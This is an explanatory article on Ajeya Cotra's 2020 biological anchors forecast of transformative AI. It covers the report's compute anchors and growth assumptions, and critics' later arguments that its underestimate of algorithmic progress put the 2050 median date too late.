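# Did the biological anchors report help or mislead AI safety strategy?

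## What did the biological anchors report say?

The biological anchors report is a draft forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra wrote it in 2019 and 2020 for her employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, and estimated a 50% chance that this would happen by about 2050. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, based on comparisons with brains, genomes and evolution, and then when somebody could pay for that much. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls it the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. He also thinks that the 2050 date no longer looks plausible, since most people in the discussion now expect such AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. People in AI safety (the field that tries to prevent disasters from advanced AI) still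 disagree about whether the report helped or misled them.

### Who wrote it, and for whom

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest funder of AI safety work when Cotra wrote the report. Reviewing it in *Biological Anchors*, Alexander (2022) estimated the foundation's wealth at $20 billion and guessed that it held most of the money in the field, so a forecast date that its staff accepted could affect how it spent millions of dollars.

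In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, argued that there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra told Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview that the foundation had acted on roughly this bet in the years before the report. She wanted to know whether a detailed case supported it.

Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she worked on the draft mainly from May 2019, three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, to July 2020, a month after GPT-3. After an internal review, she posted it on the web forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. It came as four Google documents with a Python model and a spreadsheet in which readers could try their own numbers. It gave a best-guess forecast, a conservative one and an aggressive one. Alexander counted 169 pages. Epoch AI, a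 research group that studies trends in AI and published a visual guide to the report in 2022, counted more than 200 with the appendices.

Cotra (2020) describes *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* as a work in progress that does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The project began with conversations with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the foundation's technical advisers, but the conclusions were her own. She asked readers not to share the report in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting the main charts on Twitter. In the LessWrong post, she added that the numbers were still in flux, that she had not yet incorporated all the feedback she had received, and that there might well be errors.

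Most of the report's audience probably learned about it second-hand. Karnofsky wrote a lay summary in 2021, and by early 2022 Alexander noted that a number of people were writing summaries. Epoch AI thought it likely that few people had read the whole report or knew its assumptions.

### What counts as transformative AI

In the report, "transformative AI" (TAI), Open Philanthropy's term, means software with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra quantified this as the economy growing ten times faster. She told Filan that the economy now doubles about every 25 years and would double every two and a half years with TAI. Open Philanthropy has noted that people who talk about AI and a "fourth industrial revolution" usually have a much smaller change in mind.

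The definition covers only the system's effects. Cotra deliberately left open whether the system is one program or many, and whether it has feelings, because she wanted to avoid those debates. But she needed something more concrete to estimate the cost of training, so she used a "transformative model", meaning a single trained model, as GPT-3 is, that would bring about the change once people ran copies of it everywhere. She thought a virtual worker that could do any remote job about as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person would be enough, and that something a bit less capable might be too.

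TAI is therefore not quite the same as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do everything a human can, and do it as well. The two are close enough that Alexander and others say "AGI" when they discuss Cotra's date.

The single model is a stand-in for TAI. TAI might come sooner if several specialised models could together do the same work, or later if developers could afford the computation but lacked the data or the training environments.

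### How much computation would it take?

People had forecast AGI from biology before Cotra's 2020 report. Cotra mentioned the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose circle had expected AGI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, sometime between 2010 and 2030. She thought this was too early because someone must also find the mind to run on such a computer. In machine learning that search is training, which takes vastly more computation than running the finished model.

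Her model has four steps. She estimated how much computation it would take to train TAI with 2020 methods, lowered that estimate each year to account for expected improvements in algorithms, projected how much computation a developer could afford each year, and calculated the probability that this would be enough. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

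Cotra started with the human brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a separate study by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith (2020), gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP, which gives a central figure of 10¹⁵. Cotra divided this by ten because a transformative model doesn't need to do everything a brain does. She then multiplied by about a hundred because engineered things tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (her example was the camera compared with the eye). The result was 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model handles as much data as a person handles in one second.

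Cotra next estimated the model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Typical networks of 2020 performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input. She assumed the transformative model would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, based on how fast people speak, read and react. Together these figures imply around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than a brain has synapses and well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3 has.

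The cost of training is then a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. KPᵅ is the number of data points the model needs, which grows with its size according to a formula that Cotra fitted partly to earlier training runs. H is the horizon length, which is how much experience the model must process before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting the next word. A model that plays the video game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first, and in evolution the feedback may come only after an animal has lived for years.

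(The testing organisation METR now publishes a "time horizon" for AI models. That is something else, namely the length of task that a model can complete.)

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one subjective second to several years plausible. Alexander rounds the rest of the product to 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon. Training therefore takes 10³⁰ FLOP if the model gets its feedback after one second, and about thirty thousand times as much if it has to wait a working day.

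### The six anchors

Any single value for H would have been arbitrary, so Cotra split this brain-sized network into three cases, with short, medium and long horizons. She then added three other analogies.

The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training computation on how much computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about thirty years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra raised this figure by several factors of ten because human engineers rarely match nature's efficiency.

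The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. It assumes that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ such ancestors were alive at any time. Alexander did not think the estimate's precision mattered much, because it is meant to mark an extreme upper end.

The genome anchor lies between these two. It assumes a model that does as much computing as the other brain-sized networks but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion. It also assumes a very long horizon. The intuition is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, not all possible brains, and researchers might do the same with better search methods.

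The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the medians, after Cotra's adjustments.

| Anchor | What stands in for training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
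| Long-horizon neural network | The same, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% or 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, genome-sized parameter count | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

Two anchors have two weights each because the summaries conflict. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, while Alexander gives the short horizon 20% and the long horizon 15%. The three neural-network anchors total 65% in both versions, so the difference has little effect on the median, though Alexander's version makes an early arrival slightly more likely.

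Cotra set the weights mostly by judgement, and described this step to Filan as the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". She began with equal weights and found that adjusting them hardly changed the median, although it did change the chances of TAI within five or ten years. She gave the lifetime anchor less weight because AI models had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task, and the genome anchor less weight because nobody was building models of that kind with much success. She also gave less weight to all the cheap possibilities, reasoning that if a million dollars could have bought a transformative model in 2020, somebody would already have bought one.

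What remained was still enormously uncertain. Cotra told Filan that her estimates of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

### When could anybody afford it?

The report uses three trends to turn the requirement into a date. One is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the best image classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less training computation than the original 2012 classifier to perform equally well, a halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative task that no model has yet performed. She also capped the total gain. In his post-mortem, Alexander attributes most of the forecast's error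 to her assumptions about algorithmic progress.

In 2020 a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold, and then level off.

The report also projected how much developers would be willing to spend on a training run. It extrapolated to a billion dollars in 2025 and assumed budgets would double every two years after that, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. For comparison, the Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of American GDP at its height.

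As a rough example, if algorithmic progress halves the medium-horizon anchor's compute requirement every two and a half years, the requirement falls from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 8 × 10³³ by 2025. A billion dollars would then buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too little by a factor of nearly twenty million, or 24 doublings. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets together close the gap by about 1.3 doublings a year, so a developer could afford the required compute in the mid-2040s. Cotra's model uses a probability distribution for the requirement instead of a single value, and for each year it adds up the share of the distribution that a developer could afford by then.

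At 1.3 doublings a year, a requirement a thousand times larger delays the date by only about eight years, or longer once the limits on spending and progress take effect. This is why anchors many orders of magnitude apart can produce dates within a few decades of each other, which looks suspicious at first. Alexander observed that four of the six dates fell within twenty years of 2050 and was not sure whether to find this reassuring. The assumed growth rates matter a great deal because changing them moves every anchor's date at once.

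### The headline dates

Cotra's best-guess forecast gave TAI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% before 2050, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. For 2036, the year in Karnofsky's older estimate, she gave roughly 15%. The probability stays below 90% this century partly because some anchors require more computation than anyone could ever buy on these trends.

Sources give the forecast's median date as 2050, 2052 or 2053. The model's output was 2052. According to Epoch AI, Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the estimate had. Alexander's post-mortem gives 2053 as the date the researcher Tom Davidson started from when he revised the model in 2023. Alexander does not explain the extra year, and it does not affect the dispute.

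Cotra later wrote that the results were close to her overall view at the time, but she did not take them quite literally. She thought the model overstated the chances of TAI in the near term, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and understated them in the long term, because researchers would probably find other routes to it. Her own range, which she gave Filan as "between 10 years and 80 years", was wider than the model's. Most people remember the model's median date. Cotra told Filan that she trusted the median more than the other outputs, but that Open Philanthropy cared more about the early tail, the chance that TAI would arrive well before that date.

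### The dispute in order

The main exchanges are these:

- **Late 2021:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, criticises the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Karnofsky answers him on 23 December.
- **February 2022:** Alexander reviews the report and Yudkowsky's critique in *Biological Anchors*.
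- **August 2022:** Cotra publishes her two-year update, with a median date of 2040.
- **December 2025:** Yudkowsky challenges Open Philanthropy, by then Coefficient Giving, over the report.
- **12 February 2026:** Alexander publishes his post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*
- **15 February 2026:** A reply to the post-mortem appears on LessWrong as *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*.

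## How far off is the forecast, and why?

It is too early to say that the forecast has failed, because TAI has not arrived and 2052 is 26 years away. An early arrival wouldn't strictly refute it either, because Cotra gave TAI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. But budgets, chips and algorithms have together improved much faster since 2020 than she assumed, and her date depends heavily on those rates.

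### Has the forecast failed?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that Cotra's premises were mostly right but her conclusion was about twenty years too late, judging by when people now expect AGI. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett objects that Cotra forecast transformative AI (TAI), not AGI. By her definition, the world economy would have to grow by 20–30% a year, and she noted in the report that most economists consider even 6% implausible this century. For a change that large, Barnett thinks a median date of around 2050 is still reasonable, and his own is about 2045.

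Alexander and Barnett could both be right if AI can do nearly all human work by the early 2030s but takes another decade or more to transform the economy. Cotra's definition leaves less room for this than it seems to. She asked how fast the economy would grow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable, so slow adoption by companies doesn't delay TAI in her sense. Defending 2050 requires arguing that AGI itself will come late, or that bottlenecks such as factories, raw materials and slow experiments would hold up even widely used AGI for years.

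Cotra doesn't expect such a long delay. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that AI will be better than the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer, "probably in the early 2030s". She thought such AI might need only another year or two to control enough robots to run the factories that make its own chips. If she is right, TAI would follow soon after AGI, and 2050 would be too late a forecast on either definition.

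Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that some informed people expect AGI to add 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth, while others expect the economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year at its peak. Cotra said that those who expect little change look at the last 150 years, when rich economies kept growing at about 2% a year through electricity, television and the computer, while those who expect a lot look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth sped up from perhaps 0.1% a year. The second group explains the acceleration by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, which produced more food and so more people. AI and robots that could build more AI and robots would restart that loop without waiting for people to grow up. Barnett's date doesn't require the low-growth view, since he expects growth of 20–30% a year eventually.

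People also use "AGI" loosely. Cotra recalled a panel in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of about ten panellists thought it more likely than not by 2030. Eight also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked why, some said we more or less have AGI already. If people use "AGI" to mean something like today's chatbots, their dates for it have little bearing on Cotra's forecast.

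The most sceptical forecasts come from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events. In 2022 some of them took part in the XPT, a forecasting tournament about existential risks. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their median estimate was a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070. It also puts their estimates of chip prices and spending into Cotra's model, which then gives a chance of about 35%. Expecting slower growth in computing power therefore explains only part of their scepticism. They must also have doubted that enough computation would produce TAI, or that Cotra's model was any guide to when it would arrive.

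| Forecast | What it is a forecast of | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report (2020) | TAI | 50% by 2052 |
| Cotra's two-year update (2022) | TAI | 50% by 2040 |
| XPT superforecasters (2022) | TAI | 3.75% by 2070 |
| Barnett | TAI, as the report defines it | 50% by about 2045 |
| Cotra on 80,000 Hours | AI better than the best experts at all remote work | Probably the early 2030s |
| Current range of opinion, according to Alexander (2026) | AGI | Late 2020s to 2040s |

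The table doesn't settle whether the 2050 forecast is wrong, because the earliest dates are for AGI and the later ones are mostly for TAI. The best comparison is with Cotra's own later forecasts. Within two years of finishing the report, she moved her median for TAI about ten years earlier, and she now expects something close to TAI even sooner. Barnett accepts her definition and takes recent progress seriously, but his date is still within a few years of her original forecast.

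### What Cotra underestimated

Alexander's diagnosis relies on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. He was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast, which built on Cotra's, but most of Crox's criticisms apply to both. Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, which used data that wasn't yet available to either forecaster.

The important quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a developer uses twice as much training compute as last year, and better algorithms halve the compute required for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

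The table shows how much each input grows in a year. The figures for Cotra are her halving and doubling times converted into yearly rates.

| Input | Cotra, for the years after 2025 | Davidson | Epoch AI's measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4x | 1.9x | 2.5x |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | Little growth | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Physical compute | 1.9x | 1.9x | 3.6x (Alexander) or 4x to 5x (Crox) |
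| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 2.5x | 2.5x | 10.7x (Alexander) or 12x (Crox) |

Developers have also trained models for longer, which adds to physical compute. Cotra and Davidson both left this out, which Alexander considers a reasonable simplification.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. This is probably a slip, because in the Epoch AI figures he uses, 3.6x is the growth of physical compute alone. Crox puts Davidson's total at about 2.5x, and Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5x. Using 2.5x instead of 3.6x changes how much of the forecast's error one attributes to algorithms.

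Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year but was actually about 200%. Her main source had measured progress on a single task, matching the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for tasks like matching AlexNet, but many remain for tasks at the frontier. Cotra would still have greatly underestimated progress if she had used her source's figure unadjusted, because halving the compute needed every 16 months is an improvement of only about 70% a year.

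### From growth rates to dates

Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. That is roughly the distance from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train, to the middle of Cotra's anchors. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, the number of years needed to cover the distance is:

Years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

At 2.5x a year this gives 12 / 0.40, or 30 years. The other rows work in the same way.

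| Assumption | Growth per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 | 2.5x | 30 | 2050 |
| Cotra's rates, but algorithms improve 1.7x (her source, unadjusted) | 3.1x | 24 | 2044 |
| Cotra's rates, but physical compute grows 3.6x | 4.7x | 18 | 2038 |
| Cotra's rates, but algorithms improve 3.0x | 5.6x | 16 | 2036 |
| Measured rates for both | 10.7x | 12 | 2032 |

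Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's expectations. The table roughly supports this, but correcting physical compute alone does nearly as well. With his starting figure of 3.6x, the gap takes about 22 years to close. It takes 18 years if algorithms improve at 1.7x and 13 if they improve at 3.0x, so algorithms account for almost the whole error. With the lower starting figure, which is probably correct, they account for a little over half of the difference in growth rates.

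Cotra's budget forecast complicates this in Alexander's favour. She expected budgets to grow much faster before 2025 than after it. She thought a developer could afford about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, up from GPT-3's 10²³. That is a rise of about 5x a year, at least as fast as Epoch AI measured. Her main error up to 2025 was therefore in algorithms. Her low figure for physical compute matters only from 2025 on, and it will prove wrong only if spending keeps growing as fast as it has.

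Assuming constant growth also leaves out Cotra's faster start, which would close the same gap by about 2045 instead of 2050. Her median was later than that because she limited spending and algorithmic progress, and because several of her anchors need more than twelve orders of magnitude. The measured rates would be hard to sustain because spending on the largest training run, growing 2.5x a year, would be about sixty thousand times higher after twelve years.

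An older projection by Epoch AI leaves out algorithmic progress, so adding that progress shows how much it matters. The projection puts the largest training run at about 10^28.7 FLOP in 2030 and 10^32.4 in 2040. Developers would then reach the anchor that requires the least compute in August 2030, and only three of the six by 2050. Ten years of algorithmic progress at Cotra's rate of 1.3x a year would make each FLOP about 14 times as effective, which would put developers in 2030 where the projection otherwise has them in about 2033. At 3.0x a year, each FLOP would be about 59,000 times as effective, and the equivalent year would be about 2043.

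### Davidson's model and Crox's re-run

Cotra's model left out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research before it can do everything, which Davidson added in his. A reviewer's summary in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* describes Davidson's model as similar to macroeconomic models. The model simulates the world economy, chip and software research, and AI training, including the feedback from AI doing mental work that people used to do.

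In each year of Davidson's simulation, AI can do some share of all tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. Some of those tasks are research, so automating them brings the next AI sooner. Investors also spend far more on AI once it is useful enough for them to notice. Davidson estimated that training AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022, and that training AI to do a fifth of them would take about ten thousand times less. He expected the progress from a fifth of the tasks to all of them to take around three years.

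Alexander says that this shortened the median from 2053 to 2043. But in February 2026 he judged that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, the feedback can't explain why effective compute grew so fast between 2020 and 2025, and leaving it out was not Cotra's main mistake. The feedback could still make TAI arrive sooner than any calculation that assumes constant growth would suggest.

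Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. According to Crox, Epoch AI's growth rates only moved the date when AI could do all economically valuable tasks from about 2040 to late 2034 in the model's central scenario. Crox reached 2030 by also lowering the training compute required from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

Crox based the lower requirement on what AI could already do. He estimated that the systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's model has a gap of about six orders of magnitude between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, so a little over five are left from 2.5%. The lower requirement alone moves the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. Crox also wrote three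 scenarios. The date is 2026 if growth keeps its current pace and AI can already do 10% of the tasks, 2027 or 2028 if growth slows a little, and 2035 if growth slows a lot and AI can do only 1% of the tasks. He gave 2030 as the mean.

The growth rates come from measurements, and Crox calls that update uncontroversial. The 2.5% is much closer to a guess. Crox based it on tests by METR and interviews with researchers, but admitted that the share was hard to estimate and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. Because that share is so uncertain and faster growth accounts for only about half of the change, the 2030 date is weaker evidence for Alexander's diagnosis than he makes it sound.

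### Why changing the anchors moves the date so little

Much of the early criticism was about the anchors, and the evolution anchor, with its nematodes, was easy to criticize. Alexander thinks the anchors hardly matter to the result because the highest and lowest cancel out. In his view, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

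The other reason is exponential growth. If the estimated requirement is ten times too high, the forecast is only two and a half years too late with growth of 2.5x a year, and about one year too late with growth of 10.7x a year.

The anchors can still skew the forecast, because they cancel out only if the middle one is about right. In Crox's re-run, lowering the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude brought the date forward by eight years, more than Epoch AI's growth rates did.

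Alexander suspects that all three horizon lengths were off by at least a factor of ten. He points to METR's tests, in which AI models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were improving quickly at tasks that take hours. He thinks this rules out the short-horizon anchor, presumably because such models exist and TAI does not. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, since few human projects last that long and people can divide those that do into shorter tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

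This evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR's tests don't measure the horizon length in Cotra's formula. A model could learn from feedback every few seconds and still complete a task that takes a person all day.

The commenter David Schneider-Joseph found a different problem with the starting point, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra assumed that AI would need about 2.5 orders of magnitude more computation than the brain to do the same work, give or take one order of magnitude. She based this partly on comparisons between machines and organs, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The figure was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020, because her model lowered the requirement for each year of progress after that. But these comparisons have almost nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, and Schneider-Joseph argued that the same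 method would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

If he is right, the model starts counting algorithmic progress from an arbitrary date. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it. But even if the whole penalty were a mistake, removing it would make the forecast date only about six years earlier at Cotra's growth rates, and two or three years earlier at the measured rates.

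### Compute spent on answering

Cotra counted the computation used to train a model. Since 2024, developers have also improved their models by letting them compute for longer before answering, usually by writing out long chains of reasoning. This extra computation, called test-time compute, can substitute for training because it lets a model solve problems that would otherwise need a bigger model.

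Alexander counts test-time compute as one of only two sharp changes in recent AI trends. The other was a jump in the size of training runs around 2010, which Cotra already knew about. He doubts test-time compute explains much of her error, because its effect is probably too small to notice over twelve orders of magnitude.

Some of his critics on LessWrong think it explains a great deal. Each main GPT model up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before it, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. If AI kept improving at the usual speed or faster while training compute grew more slowly, something else must have contributed more to the improvement. Others reply that developers can only keep lengthening answers for a while, because they have to pay for the extra length on every question, and for hard enough tasks an answer soon costs more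 than hiring a person.

How long test-time compute stays affordable depends on how quickly computation gets cheaper. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6x, so better use of each chip made up much of the difference. Test-time compute may therefore stay affordable for longer than its critics expect. These figures don't measure how much more capable the agents became, however. Test-time compute can't be the main reason for the forecast's error before 2024, because hardly anyone was using it on a large scale then. It mostly affects the forecast's accuracy from 2024 onward.

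### How certain are the new growth rates?

Much of this argument depends on the figure of 3.0x a year for algorithmic progress, which nobody knows precisely. According to Crox, Epoch AI's researchers based their estimate on few data points, combined different kinds of tests and couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. The gains may also depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, performs better than older designs in large models but worse in small ones, so there is no single figure for how much computation it saves.

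Another approach is to combine the effects of the known improvements, as the post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* does. It draws on a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which tested five well-known refinements, including a better tokenizer (the part that cuts text into pieces for the model), and found that together they saved less than a factor of 1.5. The post adds perhaps 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, and another 2x for tricks that the paper left out. The total is about 9x, which is surprisingly little, since algorithms would gain that much in just two years at Epoch AI's rate. The post counts some other improvements separately, such as those that let models handle long texts.

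Other estimates are far higher. One analysis estimated that the training compute needed to match earlier models' abilities falls by around 60x a year. Critics replied that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used unusually large amounts of compute for the abilities they achieved. Later models can easily match an inefficiently trained model with much less compute, which makes progress look faster than it is at the frontier.

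The date is less uncertain than it looks from these figures. In his most conservative scenario, Crox assumes algorithms improve by only 1.5x a year. If physical compute grows at the measured 3.6x, effective compute then grows 5.4x a year and covers the twelve orders of magnitude by about 2036, four years later than at the full measured rate. So the low estimates of algorithmic progress don't move the date back to 2050 unless growth in physical compute also slows.

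This growth will probably have to slow at some point. Crox thought that the current pace could last until about 2030, after which each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the next generation of data centres. There is little sign of a slowdown yet. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation grows 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Those figures include the cost of serving customers as well as training models. At 4x a year, Anthropic would be spending about $640 billion a year by late 2028. If effective compute keeps growing at 10.7x a year until 2030 and then falls back to Cotra's 2.5x, it will have grown by the twelve orders of magnitude in about 2034. For this method to still give 2050, the slowdown would have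 to start sooner, or TAI would have to take several orders of magnitude more computation than Cotra's middle anchors suggest.

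## Could the error have been seen in 2020?

Part of the error could have been seen in 2020. Cotra knew that her estimate of algorithmic progress was weak, and the studies available to her mostly pointed to faster progress than she assumed. But nobody had yet measured how quickly the algorithms behind large language models were improving, so the rest of the error only became visible later. Critics have argued since 2021 that she should not have used the method in the first place.

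### What the evidence showed

Cotra acknowledged this weakness in the report. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her statement that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Of the model's four main components, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

Cotra had more than one figure to work from. Besides the 16-month halving for image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown reported that, on fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. A 2013 study by Katja Grace covered six fields, but Cotra did not examine it in detail because it mostly predated modern machine learning. Christiano, who knew Grace's results, thought they fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months.

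Cotra settled on two to three years, slower than both figures she had looked at closely. Besides worrying about narrow benchmarks, she thought progress towards a transformative model would have to come indirectly, through improvements on other tasks, and might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would adjust the figure the other way.

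The paper Cotra relied on most, by Hernandez and Brown, contained the best clue that 16 months was too slow for language models. It reported faster progress for some game-playing systems and some transformers, as a commenter pointed out under Cotra's two-year update.

The unadjusted 16-month figure would have moved Cotra's forecast only to the mid-2040s. Another commenter under the update had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, among others, that newer data suggested a halving every year. So a better number was available two years after the report, but probably not while she was writing it.

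### One weak number in a large model

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model rested on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue and computation would keep getting cheaper. If prices fall for long enough, somebody can afford any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution. Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the dates also depended on a separate forecast of algorithmic progress, which was another reason to distrust them.

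In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander rejects nostalgebraist's main argument, which was about Moore's law, because AGI now seems likely to arrive before the law breaks down. But he thinks nostalgebraist was right to say, in an aside, that a complicated model can hinge on one or two parameters, and that some of Cotra's were little more than guesses.

Alexander had missed this himself. When he presented Open Philanthropy's side of the argument in *Biological Anchors* in 2022, he wrote that the model wasn't very sensitive to algorithmic progress. He had also tried his own numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet, using Hernandez and Brown's faster rate for algorithms. But he also made chips improve more slowly, cut the maximum budget from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth and reweighted the anchors. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do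 much. Faster algorithms made the date earlier while slower chips and smaller budgets made it later, so changing them all at once couldn't show how much each one mattered.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, identified a related flaw. Cotra used a wide range of values for the compute requirement but only one value each for how fast algorithms improve and how fast computation gets cheaper. Hobbhahn thought this made the model overconfident. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, though he had two more years of data than she had.

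If algorithms improve 3.0x a year and everything else goes as Cotra expected, developers can afford the middle of her range of requirements by about 2036. Suppose she had given that rate a one-in-four chance and kept her own rate for the rest. Her probability of TAI by 2036 would have been roughly 24% (a quarter of 50% plus three quarters of 15%) instead of 15%. She could have made this adjustment without knowing the true rate, since it only required treating the rate as uncertain.

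### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Yudkowsky (2021) made the broadest criticism in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue he posted on LessWrong on 1 December 2021. In it, he argues with earlier forecasters and then with an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain does about 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Yudkowsky says that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could forecast only the first of these.

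Yudkowsky thinks biology can't supply the other two, because brains and computers use computation in such different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when a computer can draw 20 watts, because we know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that this is absurd. We know much less about how either would use computation to think, and he argues that this ignorance is no reason to expect the two amounts to be similar.

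The imaginary spokesman replies that the model already allows for better algorithms. Yudkowsky answers that a steady rate of improvement can't represent new methods. If the compute requirement had halved every two to three years since 2006, AI would have become about 50 times more efficient by 2021. The methods of 2006 should then have matched the AI of 2021 when given 50 times as much computation. But in 2006 researchers could hardly train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra computation didn't help them much.

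So far this shows only that the anchors provide little information about the date, not that 2050 is too late. Yudkowsky has the spokesman object that if biology gives no information about the date, it can't show that the date is wrong in a particular direction. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims.

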